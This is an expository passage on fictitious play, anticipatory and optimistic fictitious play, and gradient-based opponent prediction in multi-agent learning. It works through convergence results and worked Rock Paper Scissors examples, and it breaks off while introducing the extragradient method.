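# Best responses to predicted opponent policies in multi-agent learning: when they help and when they destabilise training

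## What is a best response to a predicted opponent policy, and why use one?

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. The agents might be chess players, robot arms handling the same object, or self-driving cars in traffic. Each agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent usually improves its policy by training against the other agents' current policies or a record of their past play. It can instead predict the policy its opponent will have after the opponent's next update, and train against that prediction. A best response to a predicted opponent policy is a policy that earns the highest expected reward against the prediction.

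Game theorists studied best responses to predicted opponent policies in small games on paper, and machine-learning researchers later applied them to agents that learn by gradient steps, to populations of policies and to neural networks. Prediction can stabilise two opposed agents that would otherwise keep cycling through policies, but it can also drive apart two agents that share a goal.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

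The simplest setting is a matrix game, in which two players simultaneously choose one action each and a table gives each player's payoff. A policy in a matrix game is called a strategy. A pure strategy always picks the same action, and a mixed strategy picks actions at random with fixed probabilities.

Rock Paper Scissors is a zero-sum game in which the winner scores 1, the loser scores −1 and a draw scores 0. Suppose an opponent plays Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average, Rock scores 0 and Scissors scores −0.25, so Paper is the best response to this fixed opponent. A small change in the opponent's policy can completely change the best response. If the opponent moves a tenth of its play from Rock to Scissors, Rock scores 0.10 and Paper only 0.05, so the best response switches from all Paper to all Rock.

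A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own policy. In the only equilibrium of Rock Paper Scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. For zero-sum games, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by its exploitability, which is the value of the game (the payoff at equilibrium) minus the worst payoff an opponent can force on the policy. The value of Rock Paper Scissors is 0. Always playing Rock has exploitability 1, because an opponent who plays Paper wins every round. The half-Rock policy above has exploitability 1/4, and the equilibrium policy has exploitability 0.

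Common-interest games are at the other extreme, because every player receives the same payoff. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) studies a small one in which two agents each choose between two actions. Both receive a reward α > 0 if their actions match and a penalty k ≤ 0 if they do not. The game has two good equilibria, one where both agents choose the first action and one where both choose the second. In the other two outcomes the agents miscoordinate, meaning that they share a goal but choose actions that do not fit together. The agents are also in equilibrium, though a poor one, if each chooses between the actions with equal probability. General-sum games place no restriction on the payoffs, so the players' interests may be partly shared and partly opposed.

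Having several equilibria is harmless in a zero-sum game because, as Cloud and colleagues note, two players who choose their strategies from different equilibria are still in equilibrium. In the coordination game, if the agents choose from different equilibria, one plays the first action and the other plays the second, and both receive the penalty.

### Why the target moves

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, and its theory assumes that the agent's environment stays the same. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that adapt. An opponent with a fixed policy is just another part of the environment, so finding a best response to it is an ordinary learning problem. When both sides learn, each side's best response can change as the other's policy changes.

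Two Rock Paper Scissors players who always switch to the best response to each other's last move can cycle without improving. Suppose one has just played Rock and the other Scissors. The next pairs are Rock–Paper, Scissors–Paper, Scissors–Rock, Paper–Rock and Paper–Scissors, followed by Rock–Scissors again. Each move was the best response to the opponent's previous move, yet neither player has improved. In the coordination game, two agents who start on different actions and both switch to match the other swap actions and still don't match.

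### Fictitious play

The oldest remedy is to answer the opponent's whole history. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950, each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, write it as a running average. If x(t) is a player's average strategy after t rounds and b(t) is its best response to the opponent's average y(t), then

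x(t+1) = t/(t+1) · x(t) + 1/(t+1) · b(t),

and the opponent does the same in reverse. A player needs only its own payoffs and a tally of the other's moves. Ozdaglar and colleagues stress that the rule rests on a mistaken belief, since each player treats the opponent as if it followed one fixed strategy while that opponent is busy adapting. The averaging limits the damage: a new move in round 100 shifts the average by only a hundredth.

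The method matters beyond small tabular games because larger training systems use the same loop. For example, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure that grows a population of policies by adding best responses.

Rock Paper Scissors shows how fictitious play behaves. Both players open with Rock and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, so they make the same move in every round and one tally is enough for both. A move's score is the total it would have earned against all the opponent's moves so far, and each player picks the move with the highest score.

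| Round | Both play | Tally (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Score of Rock | Score of Paper | Score of Scissors | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper (tie) |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Scissors |
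| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Scissors |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Scissors |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock (tie) |

While both players repeat Paper, Paper's score stays the same because Paper draws with itself. Scissors' score rises by one per round and Rock's falls by one. The run ends only when Scissors overtakes Paper. By then, Rock's score is so low that the next run, of Scissors, must last longer before Rock overtakes Scissors. The runs are 1 Rock, 3 Papers, 5 Scissors, 7 Rocks, and so on through the odd numbers.

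The average strategy therefore circles the equilibrium. It is 25% Rock and 75% Paper after round 4, then Scissors leads with 56% after round 9, Rock with 50% after round 16, and Paper again with 48% after round 25. The circle shrinks, but slowly, because n runs take n² rounds and the latest run makes up a smaller and smaller share of the history. Exploitability, the top score divided by the number of rounds, is 7/100 after 100 rounds and 67/10,000 after 10,000, so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Cloud and colleagues ran the game 10,000 times with ties broken at random and saw the same slow path, so the tie-breaking order does not cause the circling.

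### How well it converges

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that the average strategies of fictitious play become unexploitable in the limit in every two-player zero-sum game. Her proof uses induction on the size of the payoff table and divides the history of play into long windows. If some action is never a best response during a window, the players are effectively playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the accumulated gap between their best scores grows very little. If every action is a best response at some point in the window, all the scores must be close together, and the gap at the end of the window cannot exceed a fixed bound. In either case, the accumulated gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round goes to zero.

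Robinson did not state a convergence rate, but her proof implies that in a game with m actions on one side and n on the other, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was always about t^(−1/2), as in the Rock Paper Scissors example.

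The conjecture has been disproved in stages. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found that play can converge almost as slowly as Robinson's bound allows, but only when an adversary chooses how to break each tie. Wang removed the need for an adversary in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), using a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and converges at t^(−1/3). Then Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no fixed negative power of t bounds the gap in every game, again without ties after the first round. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they built a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), and they checked the proof by computer. Their construction starts from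 Rock Paper Scissors and wraps each game inside a larger one, whose added actions let the old cycle run for longer and longer stretches. These games were specially built to converge slowly, and it remains open how often games met in practice behave this way.

Outside zero-sum games the average may never settle. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 3. The row player earns 1 when the numbers match, and the column player earns 1 when its number is one below the row player's, with 3 counting as one below 1. All other payoffs are 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time.

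If both players start fictitious play in Shapley's game with action 1, the column player soon does better with 3, and the row player follows. The column player then moves to 2, and the row player follows again. Finally, the column player moves to 1 and the row player returns to 1. Play also cycles in Rock Paper Scissors, but there each run of unchanged play is two rounds longer than the one before, while in Shapley's game each run tends towards 1.466 times the length of the one before. A full cycle of six runs therefore takes almost ten times as long as the previous cycle. The latest run makes up about a third of the whole history, however long the history is, and the average keeps moving around a fixed loop that never reaches the equilibrium.

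Shapley argued that fictitious play fails to converge here because the game mixes coordination and competition. Both players gain by avoiding the outcomes where both get 0, and they compete over the rest. Fictitious play does avoid those outcomes. In every round of the cycle one player gets 1, whereas at equilibrium the two players' payoffs add up to only 2/3 on average. Play that doesn't converge can therefore still give the players higher payoffs than equilibrium.

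The failure depends somewhat on the starting point. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started a game of this type from random mixed strategies and reached equilibrium about a third of the time, but most starts still cycled. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, list games where convergence is certain, including zero-sum games, games in which one player has only two actions (barring degenerate cases), and potential games, which include common-interest games. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, add three-action games in which neither player has a mixture that makes all the other's actions equally good. This excludes Shapley's game, where both players have such a mixture.

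### The average policy and the latest one

Robinson's theorem concerns the average strategy. In the Rock Paper Scissors example, the average strategy has exploitability below 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, but each player's current strategy is a pure action with exploitability 1. Average-iterate convergence means that the average strategy converges, and last-iterate convergence means that the current strategy does. A method can have the first without the second. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) recall a similar result for gradient learners. When two players with two actions each follow their payoff gradients, their average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium even when their strategies keep changing.

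In a matrix game, the average of past policies is easy to compute because it is a list of counts. The average is harder to obtain when the policy is a neural network. Fictitious self-play, a machine-learning version of fictitious play, approximates it by training on examples of past behaviour. A method whose latest policy is already good avoids that work. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes a gradual shift of attention towards last-iterate convergence for such practical reasons.

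Guaranteed convergence is slower for the latest policy than for the average policy, at least when information is scarce. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies zero-sum games in which each player sees only its own payoffs. There the average can approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2) over T rounds, while no method can guarantee better than about T^(−1/4) for the latest policy. At these rates, halving the error takes four times as many rounds for the average and sixteen times as many for the latest policy. The intuition is that a player close to equilibrium leaves its opponent nearly indifferent between actions, so the opponent's payoffs carry little information and the opponent learns slowly. The obstacle is much smaller with fuller feedback. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how, in a large family of games, to convert one learning method into another whose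 latest policies are the first method's averages.

### Four ways to predict an opponent

In modern textbook versions of fictitious play, both players update at the same time. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had them take turns, so the second player responds to an average of past moves that already includes the first player's newest one. Robinson's 1951 proof covers both versions, and she remarked that the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples, which suggests that fresher information about the opponent helps. Predicting the opponent's policy is meant to give both players this advantage at once, because each responds to the policy the other is about to have.

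One way to predict an opponent's policy is to compute the opponent's best response to one's own policy. Anticipatory fictitious play does this, then adds the predicted move to the opponent's average policy before responding. The prediction requires the opponent's payoffs and the policy the opponent is responding to. Both are available in a zero-sum game, where the opponent's payoffs are one's own with the sign reversed. The main added computation is a second best-response calculation per step.

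Another way to predict an opponent's policy is to assume that its recent change will continue. In 1993, the economist John Conlisk did this by extending a straight line through the opponent's last two strategies. The control theorists Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, used the rate of change in continuous time. Extrapolation needs only a record of what the opponent did, and Shamma and Arslan's players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. It works poorly when an opponent changes direction, which happens repeatedly in a cycling game.

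An agent can simulate the opponent's next step if the opponent learns by gradient ascent. In Zhang and Lesser's method, each player predicts the other's strategy after one such step and computes its own gradient against that prediction. The player must know the opponent's current strategy and either the opponent's gradient or the payoffs needed to compute it. It must also choose the prediction length, which is the size of the simulated step. Updates of this kind are called lookahead, and they treat the simulated step as fixed. Opponent shaping also accounts for how the agent's own change would alter that step. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced the best-known shaping method, whose exact form requires first and second derivatives of both agents' returns.

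The remaining option is to fit a model to the opponent's behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines opponent modelling as a function from the available data, such as the history of play, to an estimate of the opponent's policy. It needs enough past interaction to learn from, but no access to the opponent's payoffs or parameters, so it can be used when other methods lack an input they need. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that Foerster and colleagues used it to avoid needing the opponent's parameters. However, a model fitted to past play describes the opponent's past policy, so it can serve as a prediction only if the opponent has barely changed since, or if the model also captures how the opponent learns.

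Modelling can also run into a regress, because the opponent may be modelling the agent in turn. Reasoning the regress through to the end doesn't guarantee success. Ozdaglar and colleagues retell a classroom experiment in which students each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the student closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Real groups average around 30, so the winning number is around 20. A student who reasons all the way to 0 loses, because 0 is the best response to a wrong prediction that everyone else will also pick 0.

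An otherwise correct prediction of the opponent's next move can fail when both agents act on their predictions. Suppose the two agents in the earlier coordination game are playing different actions. Each predicts that the other will switch to match, so each stays where it is, and they remain mismatched, this time because both predicted. In Rock Paper Scissors, by contrast, an agent that predicts the next step of the cycle has a reason to stop repeating its current action early, before it overshoots.

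The computation needed to find a best response also varies enormously. In a matrix game, an extra best response means picking the largest number in a short list, but in a complex video game it can mean another run of reinforcement learning, which uses computing time that could have gone to more ordinary steps. Is the extra step worth that computation, and when does it do harm?

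## What does anticipation add to fictitious play?

Fictitious play is slow in Rock Paper Scissors because players repeat the same move for longer and longer runs. Cloud and colleagues designed anticipatory fictitious play to end these runs sooner. Each player works out how an opponent would exploit the player's own average strategy, and takes that response into account when choosing a move.

### The two-stage update

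Let x(t) be a player's average strategy after t rounds and y(t) the opponent's. An ordinary player responds to y(t). An anticipating player does two things in each round:

1. It finds c(t), the opponent's best response to x(t), and adds it to the opponent's average with the weight of a single round: y′(t) = t/(t+1) · y(t) + 1/(t+1) · c(t).
2. It finds b(t), its own best response to y′(t), and adds that to its own average: x(t+1) = t/(t+1) · x(t) + 1/(t+1) · b(t).

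The player then discards the predicted move c(t) and starts the next round from what the opponent actually played. Cloud and colleagues describe the method as fictitious play that discards every other best response it computes, which makes it easy to add to existing code. The mixture y′(t) is the average an ordinary fictitious player would have one round later. The real opponent also anticipates, so it often plays something other than c(t).

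The table below shows the method on the Rock Paper Scissors game from the previous section. Both players again open with Rock and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. In each round the player finds the best move against the real tally, adds it to the tally as a prediction, and plays the move with the highest score against the enlarged tally.

| Round | Real tally so far (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Predicted move | Scores with the prediction added | Move played |
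|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | −1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | −2, 1, 1 | Paper (tie) |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | Paper (tie) | −3, 1, 2 | Scissors |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 0, −1, 1 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1, −2, 1 | Rock (tie) |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2 | Rock (tie) | 0, 1, −1 | Paper |
| 8 | 2, 3, 2 | Scissors | 0, −1, 1 | Scissors |
| 9 | 2, 3, 3 | Scissors | 1, −2, 1 | Rock (tie) |

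The two methods make the same moves until round 4, when Paper and Scissors have equal scores against the real tally. The ordinary player breaks the tie in favour of Paper. The anticipating player has already added one more Paper to the opponent's tally, which puts Scissors ahead. From round 7 the anticipating player repeats Paper, Scissors, Rock, and the tally is level after every third round. It never plays the same move more than twice in a row, whereas the ordinary player's runs of a single move grow without limit.

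In the repeating part, the predicted move matches the opponent's real move in only one round out of three, the same rate as random guessing. The prediction still helps because it makes the player switch from its current move a little early.

Anticipation takes two best responses per round instead of one, so a fair comparison counts best responses rather than rounds. After 100 best responses, an ordinary player has finished 101 rounds and its average has exploitability 7/101, or about 0.07. An anticipating player has finished only 51 rounds, but it has played each move 17 times, so its average has exploitability 0, down from 1/50 one round earlier. After 10,000 best responses, the ordinary player's exploitability is 0.0067, and the anticipating player's is 0, down from 0.0002 one round earlier. Cloud and colleagues found that the anticipatory average also stayed close to equilibrium with random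 tie-breaking.

### Why the prediction has to be mixed with history

Cloud and colleagues started with a simpler idea, which they call naive anticipatory fictitious play. The player predicts the opponent's best response c(t) and responds only to that move, ignoring the opponent's past moves. In their early simulations it did well in cyclic games and seemed competitive with ordinary fictitious play elsewhere. In Rock Paper Scissors it is even quicker than the blended version. After an opening Rock it plays Scissors and then Paper, so it has played each move equally often after every three rounds.

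The method fails in other games because c(t) is always a pure strategy, so the naive player can only play actions that are a best response to some pure strategy. An equilibrium may need an action that is not a best response to any pure strategy. Cloud and colleagues show this with a game where one player has a fourth move, SafeRock. The table gives that player's payoffs.

| Opponent's move | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | SafeRock earns |
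|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Paper is the best reply to Rock, Scissors is the best reply to Paper, and Rock is the best reply to Scissors, earning 1 where SafeRock earns 0.99. SafeRock is never the best reply to any of these moves, but it earns 0.33 on average against an opponent who mixes the three evenly, while Rock, Paper and Scissors each earn 0.

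Solving the game gives an equilibrium in which the player with the extra move plays SafeRock about half the time, Paper a third, Scissors a sixth and Rock never. The opponent plays Rock a third of the time, Paper half and Scissors a sixth, and the value is about 0.166. The paper's appendix gives a different equilibrium, with value 0.133, which does not fit the matrix. Without SafeRock the game is ordinary Rock Paper Scissors, where no strategy can guarantee more than 0. A naive player who doesn't open with SafeRock never plays it, so however long it trains, the payoff its average strategy guarantees stays about 0.166 or more below the value of the game.

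Responding to y′(t) avoids the trap because y′(t) is a mixture, and SafeRock can be the best reply to a mixture. The player learns which mixture it faces from the opponent's history, and the prediction shifts that mixture only slightly.

### Why it still converges

Cloud and colleagues adapt Robinson's argument for ordinary fictitious play to prove that the blended version converges in every two-player zero-sum game. An ordinary player picks the action with the highest total payoff against the opponent's past moves. An anticipating player first adds one imagined opponent move to that history. If no payoff is larger than a in absolute value, the imagined move changes each action's total by at most a, so the chosen action's real total is at most 2a below the highest.

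Robinson's proof tracks which actions are a best response at some point in a window of play. Cloud and colleagues instead track which actions come within 2a of the highest total at some point. If some action never does, an anticipating player never uses it in that window, so play reduces to a smaller game, as in Robinson's proof. If every action does, the accumulated gap between the players' totals at the end of a window of t rounds is at most 4a(t+1), compared with Robinson's 4at. The rest of her proof works with slightly larger constants, so the bound on the speed of convergence has the same order as for ordinary fictitious play. For a game with 30 actions on each side, that order is t^(−1/58), which is far too weak to explain any practical advantage.

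The proof uses only the size of the prediction, so a player who added a random imagined move each round, or the same one every time, would still converge. The theorem shows that anticipation does no lasting harm in zero-sum games, but it can't show that anticipation helps. The imagined move matters less and less because the totals grow with the number of rounds while the move stays the same size. The naive version goes wrong because it discards the totals. Without them, the imagined move keeps its full influence and the proof no longer applies.

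### Where anticipation is provably faster

Cloud and colleagues prove that anticipation speeds up fictitious play in two families of games. They chose these families as simple models of two features of real games: cycles, in which each strategy beats one alternative and loses to another, and skill, in which some strategies are better than others.

In the cyclic family of games, n actions form a ring in which each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. With three actions, this is Rock Paper Scissors. For three or four actions, anticipatory fictitious play has exploitability of order 1/t after t rounds, however ties are broken. No method that averages past moves can do better in general, because a single round changes the average by only about 1/t.

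The proof bounds the highest accumulated score of any action. Playing an action raises the score of the action that beats it by 1 and lowers the score of the action it beats by 1, so the scores always sum to zero. Under anticipation, the highest score can rise above 2 only when at least three actions already have positive scores. With three actions this is impossible, since three positive numbers can't sum to zero. With four, the scores of opposite actions on the ring sum to zero, so at most two can be positive. The highest score therefore never exceeds 2, and dividing it by the number of rounds gives the 1/t rate.

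Ordinary fictitious play has no such ceiling. On a ring of any size, with random tie-breaking, its highest score keeps rising, and going from k to k+1 takes on average at most a number of rounds proportional to k. It therefore reaches a score of m within about m² rounds, so exploitability falls no faster than about 1/√t. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved a matching upper bound in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*. It holds for rings of any size and any tie-breaking rule, even when the wins have different values, provided both players start from the same strategy.

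In the other family of games, the actions form a ladder. Each action beats only the one directly below it and loses only to the one directly above, and the top action is the equilibrium. With n actions, the margin of victory shrinks from 1 at the bottom to 2/n at the top. Cloud and colleagues call these games transitive, though in a weaker sense than usual. If one action beat all the others, the game would be solved in a single step. Anticipatory fictitious play climbs one rung per round and stays at the top, while ordinary fictitious play spends longer on each rung than on the one before. With 20 actions, ordinary fictitious play takes about 300 rounds to reach the top, while anticipation takes 20 rounds and about 40 best responses. Until ordinary fictitious play reaches the top, its exploitability falls no faster than about 1/√t. After that, it keeps playing the top action, and its average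 also approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/t.

In the published version of the paper, Cloud and colleagues call both families narrow. They have no proof for rings of five or more actions, where three scores can be positive at once. They conjecture that anticipation with random tie-breaking reaches a rate of 1/t on every ring, and their simulations on a ring of 20 actions fit the conjecture. They also conjecture that some tie-breaking rule would slow anticipation to the worst-case rate of ordinary fictitious play, improving only the constant. If both conjectures are right, random tie-breaking is part of what makes the method fast on large rings.

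### Random games

To compare the two methods on less structured games, Cloud and colleagues generated 1,000 zero-sum games with 30 actions per player, drawing every payoff independently from a normal distribution. They compared the methods at equal numbers of best responses, up to 200, recording each time which method's average strategy had the better worst-case payoff.

Ordinary fictitious play was often ahead at the start. After about six best responses, each version was ahead in about half the games, and by about 130 the anticipatory version was ahead in essentially every game. A likely reason for the anticipatory version's slow start is that an average of few moves covers few actions. After six best responses, an ordinary player has added six moves to its average, but an anticipating player has added only three and discarded the other three. In a game with 30 actions, extra moves help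 a lot at that stage, and long runs have not yet become a problem.

These results count wins but don't measure the margin. A separate comparison at 100 best responses measured the margin in square games of different sizes. On average, the two methods performed about equally in small games, and anticipation's advantage grew with the number of actions. Individual larger games were also likely to show a big advantage.

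The early deficit matters because computing 130 best responses is impractical when each one is a reinforcement-learning run. One remedy is to start with a few ordinary steps and anticipate afterwards. Cloud and colleagues tested several such starts on matrix games and concluded that two ordinary steps make the anticipatory version slightly better over a short horizon. They used this start in their deep-learning experiments, which trained only 11 policies at a time.

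Independent random payoffs don't build in a ranking of strategies by skill or any particular cycles, so the simulations can't show how often anticipation would help in games met in practice.

### How slow is ordinary fictitious play?

These comparisons depend on how fast fictitious play converges without anticipation. Karlin's conjectured rate of 1/√t is false in general, but the way the counterexamples work shows why the conjecture took so long to disprove.

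In Rock Paper Scissors, the highest score after n² rounds is proportional to n, which gives the 1/√t rate. Wang's ten-action game, in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, couples three copies of Rock Paper Scissors. Fictitious play cycles through the copies, spending a long phase in each. The payoffs between copies cancel most of the progress, so each phase begins almost as if play were starting over. After K phases, about K³ rounds have passed and the highest score is about K². Dividing the score by the number of rounds gives a gap of about 1/K, or t^(−1/3).

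Abernethy and colleagues keep only one copy of the smaller game and add actions that restore its starting scores after each phase. Each layer adds one to both exponents, so the game takes K⁴ rounds to reach a score of K³, then K⁵ to reach K⁴. Slower games need more actions, with 20 per player for a rate of t^(−1/4) and 76 for t^(−1/8). Abernethy and colleagues also found a seven-action game with Wang's rate of t^(−1/3). It is still unknown how slow fictitious play can be for a given number of actions when no adversary chooses the tie-breaks.

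Their analysis covers only ordinary fictitious play. The general guarantee for anticipation is no better than Robinson's bound, so it is also unknown whether anticipation would avoid slow convergence in these games.

Besides the rings above, the 1/√t rate holds for games whose payoffs are positive when the players' actions match and zero otherwise, as long as the tie-breaking order is fixed. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which general feature of a game guarantees this rate. Markakis and Santorinaios note that the conjecture is also open for random games, where ordinary fictitious play seems to converge at about 1/√t in practice. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent advantage for anticipation in random games, so their baseline there probably converged at about the conjectured rate, not at one of the pathological ones.

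Discrete rounds slow fictitious play because players can react to a change of best response only after it has happened, which makes them overshoot. If players could adjust their averages continuously, fictitious play would converge at a rate of 1/t in every zero-sum game, as Christopher Harris proved in 1998.

Markakis and Santorinaios address the overshoot by changing the step size. Their method, almost greedy fictitious play, computes the ordinary best responses and moves both averages towards them by the fraction that makes the resulting pair least exploitable. In Rock Paper Scissors, starting from all Rock, the ideal steps are 2/3 towards Paper, 1/2 towards Scissors, 1/3 towards Rock and 1/4 towards Paper, and exploitability after each step is 1/3, 1/6, 1/9 and 1/12. Each step stops exactly where the best response is about to change, so there are no runs of the same best response.

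Stopping there leaves the old and new best responses tied. If the tie-break picks the old one, the ideal next step is 0 and the method is stuck. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore make every step at least a small δ. With that change they prove a rate of 1/t down to a small error that depends on δ. The constant in their rate depends on the game, and they couldn't bound it. On a random game with 50 actions per player, their method took a little over 4 seconds to reach a gap of 0.0001, and ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds.

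This method solves a matrix game faster, but it is less like learning. It chooses the step jointly for both players by measuring how exploitable their strategies would be at many possible step sizes, which takes little compute when the payoffs are in a table. An anticipating player needs only one additional best response, which reinforcement learning can approximate.

### Cheaper predictions

Other ways to predict the opponent don't require computing even the additional best response. Conlisk (1993), in *Adaptation in games*, had two players respond to straight-line forecasts of each other's strategies. These forecasts don't use the opponent's payoffs, so a player who extrapolates can detect a change of direction only after it shows up in the opponent's play. An anticipating player uses the payoffs to work out what the opponent would gain from doing, and so can predict the change before the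 opponent makes it.

Conlisk's companion paper, *Adaptive tactics in games* (1993), proposed two kinds of "defensive adaptation" that come closer to anticipation. As Cloud and colleagues describe them, the player takes into account the opponent's payoffs so far, but does not compute the move those payoffs would lead the opponent to make and respond to it. Computing and responding to that move is the step that defines anticipatory fictitious play.

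*Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic fictitious play, a recent version of extrapolation. Let S(t) list the total payoff each action would have earned against the opponent's moves up to round t. An ordinary player picks the action with the highest entry in S(t). An optimistic player uses S(t) + [S(t) − S(t−1)], which extends the last change by one more round and so counts the opponent's latest move twice. The method needs one best response per round and no knowledge of the opponent's payoffs.

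In the Rock Paper Scissors game above, optimistic fictitious play makes the same moves as the anticipatory version: Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors, Scissors, Rock, then Paper, Scissors, Rock repeatedly. The anticipatory version computes two best responses per round, while the optimistic version computes one. The agreement is specific to this small game, but it shows that prediction doesn't always need the extra best response to work.

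Lazarsfeld and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best fixed action. The two players' total regret divided by the number of rounds equals the sum of their average strategies' exploitabilities. The table shows total regret after 10,000 rounds, averaged over 100 random starts, for rings and for games with random payoffs between 0 and 1.

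| Game | Actions per player | Ordinary | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 15 | 235.6 | 2.9 |
| Ring | 25 | 242.2 | 2.9 |
| Ring | 50 | 242.7 | 2.5 |
| Random | 15 | 116.2 | 4.3 |
| Random | 25 | 118.6 | 5.7 |
| Random | 50 | 177.0 | 13.0 |

On rings, optimism cuts the regret by a factor of 80 to 100 at every size. On random games, the factor falls from 27 with 15 actions to 14 with 50. Cloud and colleagues instead saw anticipation's advantage grow with size, but they measured it after only 100 best responses, so the two trends may describe different stages of learning. They compared anticipation only with ordinary fictitious play, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues did not test anticipation, so neither set of experiments shows whether anticipation or optimism makes better use of a best response.

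Lazarsfeld and colleagues' proof that the regret stays below a constant covers only zero-sum games with two actions per player and a single equilibrium in which both players mix. Constant regret means that the average strategies converge at a rate of 1/t. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use the term energy for the sum of the two players' highest accumulated payoffs, which equals the total regret. In ordinary fictitious play the energy never falls, and it rises whenever a player's latest move turns out to no longer be the best one. In optimistic fictitious play the energy can't rise in a round if the forecast totals and the real totals after that round have the same best responses. The forecast can therefore help without being accurate, as long as it leads to the right action.

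Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in a two-action game, the forecast always points to the right action once the energy is above a certain level, so the energy can't keep growing. In larger games, the forecast sometimes points to the wrong action, and the energy rises in some rounds. The experiments suggest that these rises don't accumulate, but no one has proved it.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues also asked whether players get the same benefit without prediction in alternating fictitious play, where they take turns and so have fresher information. They proved that, from nearly all starting strategies, its regret still grows at least as fast as √t in Matching Pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At best, then, taking turns improves the constant in the 1/√t rate, not the rate itself. Counting the opponent's latest move twice stops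 the overshoot, but only knowing that move does not, even in a game with two actions.

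## Why does looking one step ahead stop learners from cycling, and when does it fail to?

A fictitious player switches abruptly from one action to another, whereas most machine-learning agents change gradually. An agent whose policy depends on adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, changes them by taking a small step along the gradient, the direction that raises its payoff fastest. The step size sets how far it moves. Two gradient learners with opposed payoffs also cycle. Predicting the opponent's next step can turn the cycle into a spiral towards the equilibrium, but only for some step sizes, prediction lengths and games.

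### The simplest game that cycles

Suppose one player chooses a number x to make the product xy large, while the other chooses y to make it small. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, since neither player can change the product while the other's number is 0. Matching Pennies is the same game up to scale, if x and y are each player's probability of showing heads minus one half.

Raising x slightly raises the product by y times as much, so the x player's gradient is y. The y player's gradient is −x. If both take a step of size h at the same moment, they move to

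x′ = x + h·y and y′ = y − h·x.

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x + hy)² + (y − hx)², which simplifies to (1 + h²)(x² + y²) because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²), which is above 1 for every step size. This happens because each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the players' current position, so it moves them off their current circle along a tangent. A smaller step only makes them drift outwards more slowly.

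The extragradient method, which comes from optimisation, adds a trial step. The players first compute the positions x + hy and y − hx. They then work out their gradients at these trial positions, go back to where they started and take the real step with the new gradients:

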